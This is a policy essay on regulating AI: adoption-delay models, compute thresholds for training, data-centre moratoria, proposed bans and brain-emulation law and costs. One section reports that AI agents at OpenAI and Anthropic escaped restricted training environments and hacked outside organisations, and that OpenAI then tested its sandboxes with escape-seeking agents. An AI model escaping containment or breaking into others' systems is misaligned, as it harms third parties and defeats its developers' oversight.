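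The AI Act partly supports this reply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into a system for its own use may count as having put it on the market, and the exception for purely internal work does not cover models with systemic risk. So a leading laboratory that gives its staff in Europe a tool based on its strongest model may already have duties under the Act.

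Rules on access can also affect the laboratories that develop AI. The order against Fable and Mythos covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of the company's staff could not lawfully use its models while the order applied. Limits on sales also slow development, as Korzekwa argues, if customers pay for the next round of training. Rules in housing or medicine cut laboratories' income only a little, because programmers and office workers can still buy AI. A rule that closed the whole American market for a year would cut it much more.

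### When slow adoption can be the best policy

Delaying a new technology postpones its benefits, but it can also give society time to learn whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this trade-off. In the model, every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and may switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might have a hidden danger, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the danger appears, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back and will continue to suffer damage. The danger becomes less likely to exist with each year that passes without it appearing.

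A sector should switch when a year's extra output is worth more than the expected loss. If the two technologies suit the sector equally well, the rule is

Q_N − Q_O > μ · λ · η · [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) · Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the chance that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger becomes apparent, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the interest rate used to value the future. The term in brackets is the total lasting loss to a sector that can't go back.

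Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20 percent chance of danger, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors that have switched would get stuck. The interest rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the new one grows by 2.6 percent from the same starting point. For a sector where the damage would be three times output, the rule gives these figures, with the old technology's output in each year set at 1:

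| Year | Chance that the danger exists | Extra output from switching | Expected loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 35 | 4.2% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 3.3% | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The sector should wait about 35 years. In the full illustration, where damages range from one to five times output, the last sectors switch after about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, its damage to anyone who can't switch away from it grows along with its abilities. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with the enormous gains still to come.

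The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At an interest rate of 4 percent and growth of 3.8 percent, damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage today. At 6 percent, under the same rule, the sector in the table should switch after about 17 years if the technology grows by 3.8 percent and after about 25 years if it grows by 2.6 percent. The better technology then spreads sooner in that sector, as common sense would suggest.

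Irreversibility matters even more. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The speed of learning matters too. If a hidden danger would become apparent after two years on average instead of twenty, the sector in the table should wait about 11 years, at the original growth and interest rates. The case for very long delay also depends on the assumption that the damage would exceed everything the technology produces. When damages are smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt more widely.

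The model assumes that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same rate however few people use it, which may be the assumption that fits AI least well. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, though they accept that people might learn more from early use. If people discover the dangers of AI mainly by using it, they would learn little during a general delay, and a trial in a few sectors would be better. The model also has only one society, so no rival can adopt first, and it assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone buys it. This last assumption is a mathematical version of the laboratory reply. If sales pay for research, slow adoption would also slow the technology's improvement.

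In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that, where separate taxes are impractical, a government could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, and let the other sectors choose whether to adopt it.

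They cite the EU's high-risk category as an example of this approach, in which a government restricts sensitive sectors first and lifts the restrictions as evidence of safety accumulates. The EU has since postponed its restrictions, so companies there can sell AI for hiring and policing now and will have to meet the restrictions at the end of 2027.

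## Limits on training advanced AI

Laws on release and use apply to a model that already exists. A government could act earlier by limiting training, in which a developer feeds a model enormous numbers of examples and adjusts it until its answers improve. Neither the EU nor the United States has capped the size of a training run. In 2026, however, American states and counties paused data centre construction, two leading AI companies stopped some of their own training, and members of Congress proposed banning the most advanced AI work.

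### Why training can be regulated

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, so the best ones have usually needed the largest training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that this makes AI easier to regulate than it seemed a decade earlier. They expect limits on runs beyond about 10^27 FLOP to be enforceable "for some time" because of the resources such runs need.

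The number of chips that a run needs is

N = C / (s · u · t)

where C is the training compute, s the top speed of one chip, u the share of that speed it reaches in practice and t the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP lasting 100 days takes about 146,000 H100s. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 200 megawatts. Newer chips would reduce both figures.

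A site of that size is hard to hide. Its owner needs a grid connection, planning permission and chips that very few companies can make, and a government can deny the owner any of these.

### The argument that limits won't hold

Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI could cause explosive growth, defined as a rise in world output of 30 percent or more in a year. They count regulation among the strongest reasons to doubt it. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from some kinds of work, or use copyright law to deny developers data. A large, visible failure might frighten them into doing so.

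They still judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. Governments will treat better AI as a matter of national security, so any agreement to slow down will be imperfect. AI that could do most human work would be worth far more than any recent invention, so governments would have a reason to allow it and companies would have a reason to evade a ban. Training keeps getting cheaper as methods and chips improve, so more people could do it, and enforcing a limit would take ever wider surveillance. They also find no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay the growth from earlier technologies on this scale. The closest attempt they know of is Britain's ban on exporting textile machines, which they consider a failure.

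A limit would have to hold across most of the world for several decades to block explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, accepts that the right rules could slow or even halt rapid advances, but not indefinitely.

The paper therefore compares AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear electricity. A country that gives up reactors can burn gas instead, but one without advanced AI might fall far behind in wealth and military strength. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that arms control has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

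This comparison is less discouraging than they suggest, because states abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they considered. Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. A rule that delayed AI for ten years and then collapsed would fail their test, since the explosive growth would still come, but someone who wanted that time to make AI safer would consider the rule a success.

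A simple calculation shows how much delay could remain even if one country refused to join a ban. Suppose that this country produces a tenth of world output and grows by 40 percent a year, a rate the paper cites from a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. World growth is then

G = 0.40 · s + 0.03 · (1 − s)

where s is the country's share of world output. G starts at 6.7 percent and reaches 30 percent only when s reaches 73 percent, which takes about ten years. One permissive country would defeat the ban in the end, provided it could get enough energy and chips. Other governments would have much of that decade to respond, though many would probably drop their own bans once they saw the results.

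The British evidence supports the argument only weakly, because Britain restricted foreigners, while a limit on training would restrict the developers themselves. Nobody has tried to hold back a technology this valuable by restricting its developers, so there is no record of such limits succeeding or failing.

### How a compute threshold erodes

The premise about falling costs is the easiest to put into numbers. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. But algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so developers need less compute to reach the same result. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C₀ today will take, after t years,

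C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose a result needs 10^27 FLOP today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, in five years the same result will need 10^27 / 243, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At sixfold a year, it will need 10^27 / 7,776, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite two measured rates, both for computer vision. Efficiency doubled every 16 months according to a 2020 estimate, and every nine months according to their own 2022 estimate. Threefold growth a year is slightly faster than the second rate, and sixfold is much faster than either. The last column of the table uses a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in a bill now before Congress.

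| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed in five years | H100s for a 100-day run | Years until the result needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling in 16 months) | 7 × 10^25 | 10,900 | 8.9 |
| 2.5-fold (doubling in 9 months) | 1 × 10^25 | 1,400 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 600 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 | 19 | 2.6 |

A fixed threshold therefore delays a given capability for a few years and then stops covering it. The law would still cover larger training runs that produce better models, but anyone with 600 chips, or perhaps 19, could legally train the model that once took 146,000 chips.

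Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu assume it costs about $60,000 to buy an H100 and power it for three years, which puts the 10^27 run at roughly $800 million. They also cite an estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the same result would cost about $800,000 after five years.

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers anyone who runs about 1,500 H100s for 100 days, which takes about two megawatts. If the regulator cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, after five years it would cover anyone who runs six H100s for the same period. The regulator would then have to monitor university departments and small companies, which is the surveillance that Erdil and Besiroglu predict.

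They use the human brain to show how far the decline could go. They cite a best guess that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years of life, a tenth of the proposed limit. This leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain, and they expect the first AI systems able to replace human workers to need much more compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the estimates of these rates have wide margins of error and may not hold across many further orders of magnitude. Progress in image recognition may also be a poor guide to progress in systems that write software or do research. Developers find and test many new methods on large clusters of chips, so a strict limit could slow the improvements that would undermine it. However, a threshold on training does not count the computing power that a finished model uses to answer a question,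 and a model that works on a problem for longer can often do better. A developer near the limit could train less and use more computing power to answer questions.

### Pauses on data centres

The expectation that large sites would be easy to restrict has held up well. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's grid, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

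The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, eight weeks later, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some construction permits still being approved in October, during the permit pause. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

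The delay in Texas is hard to measure because many of the projects were never likely to happen. In August the grid-connection queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 gigawatts, about five times Texas's record peak demand. ERCOT has since put only 204 projects, totaling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier. An eight-week halt to permits may also add no delay if the site is still waiting for its grid connection.

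Other places have also paused construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause it. New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause in July, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) describes a stricter bill on its way to her desk. The sources for the local pauses below are ServerNews, KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026) and CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

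| Place | What the pause covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | New applications for data centres and electrical substations | 12 months from 15 September 2026 |
| Oklahoma City | Building and rezoning permits for sites above 75 megawatts | To the end of 2027 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Building and rezoning permits for all data centres | To the end of June 2027 |
| Denton, Texas | Approval of new data centres | 90 days |

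More states may pause data center approvals. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the request a de facto moratorium. In Texas, Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to halt approvals until lawmakers pass stricter rules. New Mexico's incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has pledged to order a pause on her first day, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are discussing an 18-month pause.

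Local governments choose temporary pauses largely for legal reasons. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent local ban on a lawful use of land. Some of the pauses have had little practical effect so far. Oklahoma City has exempted two projects, and an Edmond council member said that no data centre developer had ever approached the city.

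Loudoun County is a more serious case. It has 245 data centres built or under construction, the largest concentration in the world, and expects them to provide $1.3 billion, or 40 percent of its revenue, in 2027. Its board still voted seven to one for the pause, with one abstention. Erdil and Besiroglu reason from the enormous total value of AI, but most of that value goes to people who live elsewhere. Residents near a site put up with the noise and worry about their electricity bills. Opposition to reactors grew in the same way, so at the local level AI has come to resemble nuclear electricity more than nuclear weapons.

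Voters have also supported restrictions on data centres, though few of them were trying to slow AI research. Accounts differ on how many ballot measures succeeded. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40 in November. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 out of roughly 45, and attributes the successes mainly to concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

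How much could such pauses slow it anyway? On the Institute for Progress's figures, new chips and better methods together increase effective computing power about 13-fold a year. If no developer received any new chips for a year, only the methods would improve. The delay in months would be

D = 12 · (1 − ln(m) / ln(13))

where m is the yearly gain from methods. D is about seven months if methods improve threefold, and less than four if they improve sixfold. A year's pause on construction, even a nationwide one, would do less than this, because companies could finish sites already under way, put new chips in old buildings or build abroad. A pause in one county mostly moves the work to another.

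### Companies that stopped their own training

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of restricted testing and training environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies responded by halting part of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
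|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |

No law required any of these pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration when it delayed its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It still paused some training six months later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

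The pauses count against the idea that the rewards of AI are too large for anyone to stop even briefly. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that attacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation. They also gave up very little, because other research continued during each pause, so the next model was probably delayed by less time than the pause lasted.

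The pauses also had a clear way to end, as the recombinant DNA moratorium did. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September halt, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and then resumed training. OpenAI set this test and judged the results itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A pause over a software flaw can end when engineers fix it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a much more capable model would stay under human control,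 so a pause over that worry could last far longer.

### Proposals for a binding limit

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train or modify a model above 10^25 FLOP, or release one that was not already out. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the department's head would adjust the threshold yearly and that reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

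After the pause, developers would need authorisation to build advanced models and approval to release them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). This resembles the two-stage licensing of American reactors, in which utilities suffered most when requirements changed between stages. A department that revised its threshold and safety rules every year could create the same problem for AI developers.

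Supporters of binding rules argue that the companies can't police themselves and that the worst outcome would be irreversible. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A company has much less to gain from telling legislators that its product could end in disaster than from describing it as immensely powerful. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants mandatory audits of advanced AI developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, a government that waits for better evidence may find it harder to get.

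Opponents mainly argue that slowing down would help China. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, China would close the six-and-a-half-month gap in about that time. It would probably take somewhat longer, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil. A three-month pause might therefore reduce the American lead only slightly. But the bill's pause has no end date, and staffing a new department and writing its rules would very likely take more than half a year. Sanders and Casar call for international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any were reached.

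Another difficulty is that the permanent ban depends on what a system can do, which a developer may not know until after training. Inspectors can check the compute threshold before training, but it is a rough guide to danger and becomes less accurate each year. As an attempted fix, the bill also restricts systems that could help to create superintelligence. That category could be very broad, since programmers already use AI to write the software for new models.

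The bill is still in committee. Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump would probably veto the bill, because his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if the Democrats in those 259 and 56 seats all voted for it, supporters would also need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

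More modest proposals have a better chance of becoming law, including two that would not cap the size of training runs. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to give the government the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

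### The White House accord and the talks with China

For now the federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which sets no limit on training. Trump and the heads of the companies signed it in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The auditors could make later rules easier to enforce, because they would give the government a source of information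 other than the companies' own announcements.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it would meet by November. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing ways of testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

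These accounts contain no sign that the two governments discussed limiting training. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. So far, this fits Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that rivalry would keep cooperation weak. But the governments are talking about shared dangers, as nuclear rivals did before they limited their weapons.

A limit on training would be easier to verify than a promise about who makes decisions in a war. Inspectors could count chips and measure power use at a few very large sites, and chipmakers' sales records would help them find undeclared sites. They would still need access to the sites to learn what the chips were doing. Verification becomes harder the longer the two countries wait. If efficiency improves threefold a year, inspectors who would be looking for 146,000 chips today would be looking for 600 in five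 years.

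## Brain emulation: the work still to do and the laws that touch it

A brain emulation would also run in a data centre, but that is the last step. Researchers would first have to practise on animals, obtain a human brain, record how living neurons behave, and scan dead tissue finely enough to trace every connection. Different laws apply at each step, and legislators wrote most of them for other purposes.

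*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a demanding minimum for an emulation. It must include about 95 percent of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of their connections and the main differences between cell types, and it must reproduce the timing of individual signals. It must also match the brain's internal workings, so even a convincing chatbot trained to imitate someone would not count.

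### What researchers have mapped so far

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Zanichelli and colleagues list the progress up to 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | unfinished |
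| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre out of 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre out of more than a million |

A connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the worm's since 1986, but nobody has yet fully emulated a worm. The map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how each neuron responds to its inputs, which researchers have to work out from recordings of living brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons considers the lack of this data the central problem. No experiment has recorded every neuron in any adult animal. The best worm recordings capture about half the neurons for a few minutes, and only if the worm can't move, because a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second.

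Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fly's complete wiring and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

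### The Eon fly

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly controlled by a simulated fly brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that the simulated brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, is connected to a body in a physics simulator, and produces several behaviours. Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to the brain-emulation group Carboncopies, and millions of people saw the posts.

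Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. In it, the company called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited other groups with the connectome and brain models. Eon had joined an existing brain model to an existing body model and got the pair to react to a virtual world. This is useful because a brain model without a body can't be tested on behaviour.

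Eon's fly model is much less than an upload. The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the legs when the model seemed to have no spinal cord, and whether it showed any known sign of working memory. The cord matters a good deal because the fly's brain does not coordinate behaviour alone. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which local circuits throughout the body work together to coordinate behaviour. If Eon left those circuits out, other software had to do that coordination.

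Some of the doubters were on Eon's side. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, as saying that he had told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Going by the company's own figure, the model also had only about 90 percent of a fly's neurons, just short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set. (One of their co-authors owns shares in Eon.)

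### Animals before people

Eon needed no licence because animal-research laws almost everywhere exclude insects. These laws begin to apply at about the next size of brain, that of the larval zebrafish. European and British law protects fish larvae once they can feed themselves, which for zebrafish is at around five days old, and emulation researchers use larvae five to seven days old.

Cost has been the main obstacle to mapping a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. In 2025 Google released a tracing tool called PATHFINDER that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now expects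 the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars at most and later ones tens of millions.

The law adds little to the work still to do. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research. Laboratories with federal grants still need approval from an animal-care committee, but a private company could scan mice without a federal licence. Companies could ignore the recombinant DNA guidelines because of the same gap. In the EU, a project on live mice needs authorisation, and officials normally have 40 working days to decide.

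A cautious project would test its methods on a primate before a person, and recording from a monkey's brain takes surgery. EU law allows experiments on monkeys only for certain purposes, and only if no other species will do. It bans experiments on great apes almost entirely. Public opposition can be a bigger obstacle than the law. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis announced in 2020 that he was moving his primate research from Germany to Shanghai, after a long campaign by animal-rights activists and a criminal case that ended without a conviction. Brain research has already moved abroad in at least one case, then, though the dispute was not about emulation.

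### Obtaining a human brain

Consent is fairly easy to get. Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies to research and lets relatives donate the body of someone who had not refused. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 also requires consent, and a regulator licenses the places that store the tissue. Neither law mentions emulation, so a donor who agreed to "research" may have formally agreed to a scan that nobody described to them.

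Timing is a harder problem because brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes once blood stops flowing, and a donated body may take hours to reach a laboratory. The cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in the table avoided this problem because surgeons had removed it from a living patient while treating her epilepsy.

The best-tested method for preserving a whole brain pumps a chemical fixative through the blood vessels and then cools the brain for long-term storage. In 2018 the method won a prize from Hayworth's foundation for preserving a pig's brain with its connections apparently intact. The fixative is lethal, so a team would have to either start very soon after death or cause the death itself. That year the start-up Nectome proposed combining the method with assisted dying in California, and MIT ended a research contract with the company after neuroscientists objected.

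California's aid-in-dying law does not allow Nectome's procedure to cause the patient's death. It lets a terminally ill adult take a prescribed drug but forbids anyone else to end the patient's life. A preservation team could wait nearby but could start only after someone had pronounced the patient dead. In Canada and the Netherlands, a doctor may give the drug, but only to patients who meet medical criteria. A healthy volunteer who wanted to be copied would not qualify in any of these places.

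Other rules apply to storage for the person's own future benefit. In 2006, France's highest administrative court refused to let a family keep a relative's body frozen, because French law provided for burial or cremation. British Columbia forbids the sale of preservation services that promise later revival. People can avoid both restrictions by arranging to be preserved elsewhere.

All this matters much less to the first scientific projects than to someone who hopes to wake up as an emulation. Schons doubts that anyone will soon copy a particular person's memories and character, and expects the first human emulation to be generic, with data pooled from many people. Ordinary donors would be enough for a generic emulation.

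### Recording and scanning

Pooled data would still have to include the activity of living human neurons. An implanted electrode array can follow about a thousand neurons at a time and damages tissue when inserted. Optical methods can follow up to a million, but only near the brain's surface and only in neurons genetically altered to glow. No ethics committee would let researchers open a healthy person's skull to make these recordings. Technology limits them even more than ethics rules do. Reading the human brain's 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would take 17 trillion measurements a second, and the best optical recordings make about 20 million. Researchers therefore hope to infer activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a large brain.

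Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy statutes in 2024, mainly because of headsets and other consumer devices that read brain signals. Both states define neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A scan of a dead brain measures structure rather than activity, so it seems to fall outside both laws, even though it could reveal far more about the person than a headset does.

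Most other legal protections also end at death. The EU's privacy law does not cover the dead, although member countries may add their own rules, and the American rules on research with human subjects apply only to living individuals. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is more relevant because it covers the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy and require informed consent, but it isn't binding.

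How much equipment would a human scan take? A rough and unreviewed estimate from 2026 starts from expansion microscopy, a method that swells tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses. The number of microscopes is

N = V / (r · T)

where V is the volume of the brain, r the volume one microscope can image in a year and T the number of years. A human brain takes up about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. In a published test, one microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours, or about 1.3 a year, so a one-year scan would need some 900,000 microscopes. Newer instruments read images 56 times as fast. With them, the number falls to about 16,000.

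The 56-fold gain is the weakest part of the estimate. The fast instruments do not yet have the resolution to trace every connection, and nobody has combined them with the best method of preparing tissue. The estimate also assumes one round of staining, the step that marks particular proteins. If an emulation needs more rounds to identify all the types of synapse, the work grows in proportion.

The microscope parts would cost $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 people would have to process 1.2 million small blocks of tissue. The whole scan might cost about $4 billion, whereas Schons, extrapolating from the mouse, estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome. The $4 billion figure depends on the untested combination, so it is better treated as a target than as a price.

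These assumptions also affect how easily a government could notice a scan. Manufacturers make only a few hundred such research microscopes a year, so an order for 16,000 would be hard to miss. An organisation willing to spread the work over ten years would need only 1,600. No law requires a licence for either purchase.

The raw images from scanning a human brain would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion one-terabyte drives. Even after a hundredfold compression, renting cloud storage for them would cost about $2.4 billion a year. But the finished connectome might take only a few petabytes, and three petabytes fit on 150 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Someone could carry those drives across a border more easily than Samuel Slater's rivals could ship a spinning frame, so controls would work better before the scan than after it.

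### Running one

The 2026 estimate also covers the computing power needed. It starts from data behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. Running that in real time would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or roughly twice as much if the synapses change with experience, which the emulation needs in order to learn.

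Most of this work is wasted, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. If the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and stores some numbers less precisely, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP a second. Memory then becomes the limit, since the state of all 170 trillion synapses has to stay on the chips whether or not they are active. The number of chips is

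N = S · b / M

where S is the number of synapses, b the bytes needed for each and M the memory of one chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. At about 20 bytes a synapse, the total is 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 H100s. Leaving out the weakest synapses could bring this down to about 20,000, or even 10,000, but nobody has checked whether a realistic brain model survives such pruning.

At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation running on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour and think at about human speed, or perhaps five times faster. By ChinaTalk's figures, all the AI chips in the world as of April 2026 could have run only about 1,100 emulations.

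The rules on AI computing would fit such a machine badly:

| Rule | Limit | One emulation on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and permit pauses in Texas and Oklahoma City | 75 megawatts | about 28 megawatts, so below the limit |
| US licence for renting chips to Chinese companies | about 760 H100s | far above the limit |
| Sanders and Casar's bill on AI training | 10^25 FLOP | passes it after about six months, if running counts as training |

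The last row is ambiguous because an emulation that learns from experience changes its own synapses as it runs. A regulator might treat those changes as modifying a model, even if the emulation's owner might consider them part of thinking.

American chip controls also rate chips mainly by speed, while an emulation mostly needs memory. Nvidia's H20 is slower than the H100 and has less than a sixth of its official rating, but it has more memory, at 96 gigabytes. About 21,000 H20s might therefore replace 25,000 H100s for emulation. A government that wanted to control emulations through hardware would need a different measure.

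Chip counts could also become useless. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a best guess of 10^15 FLOP a second for the brain, which is hundreds of times less than the detailed simulation needs. If someone learned to compress an emulation that far without spoiling it, it might run on a handful of chips, and inspectors looking for warehouses would miss it. It is equally possible that a faithful emulation needs more biological detail than the 40,000-chip estimate allows for, and therefore more chips.

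### Would an emulation be a person?

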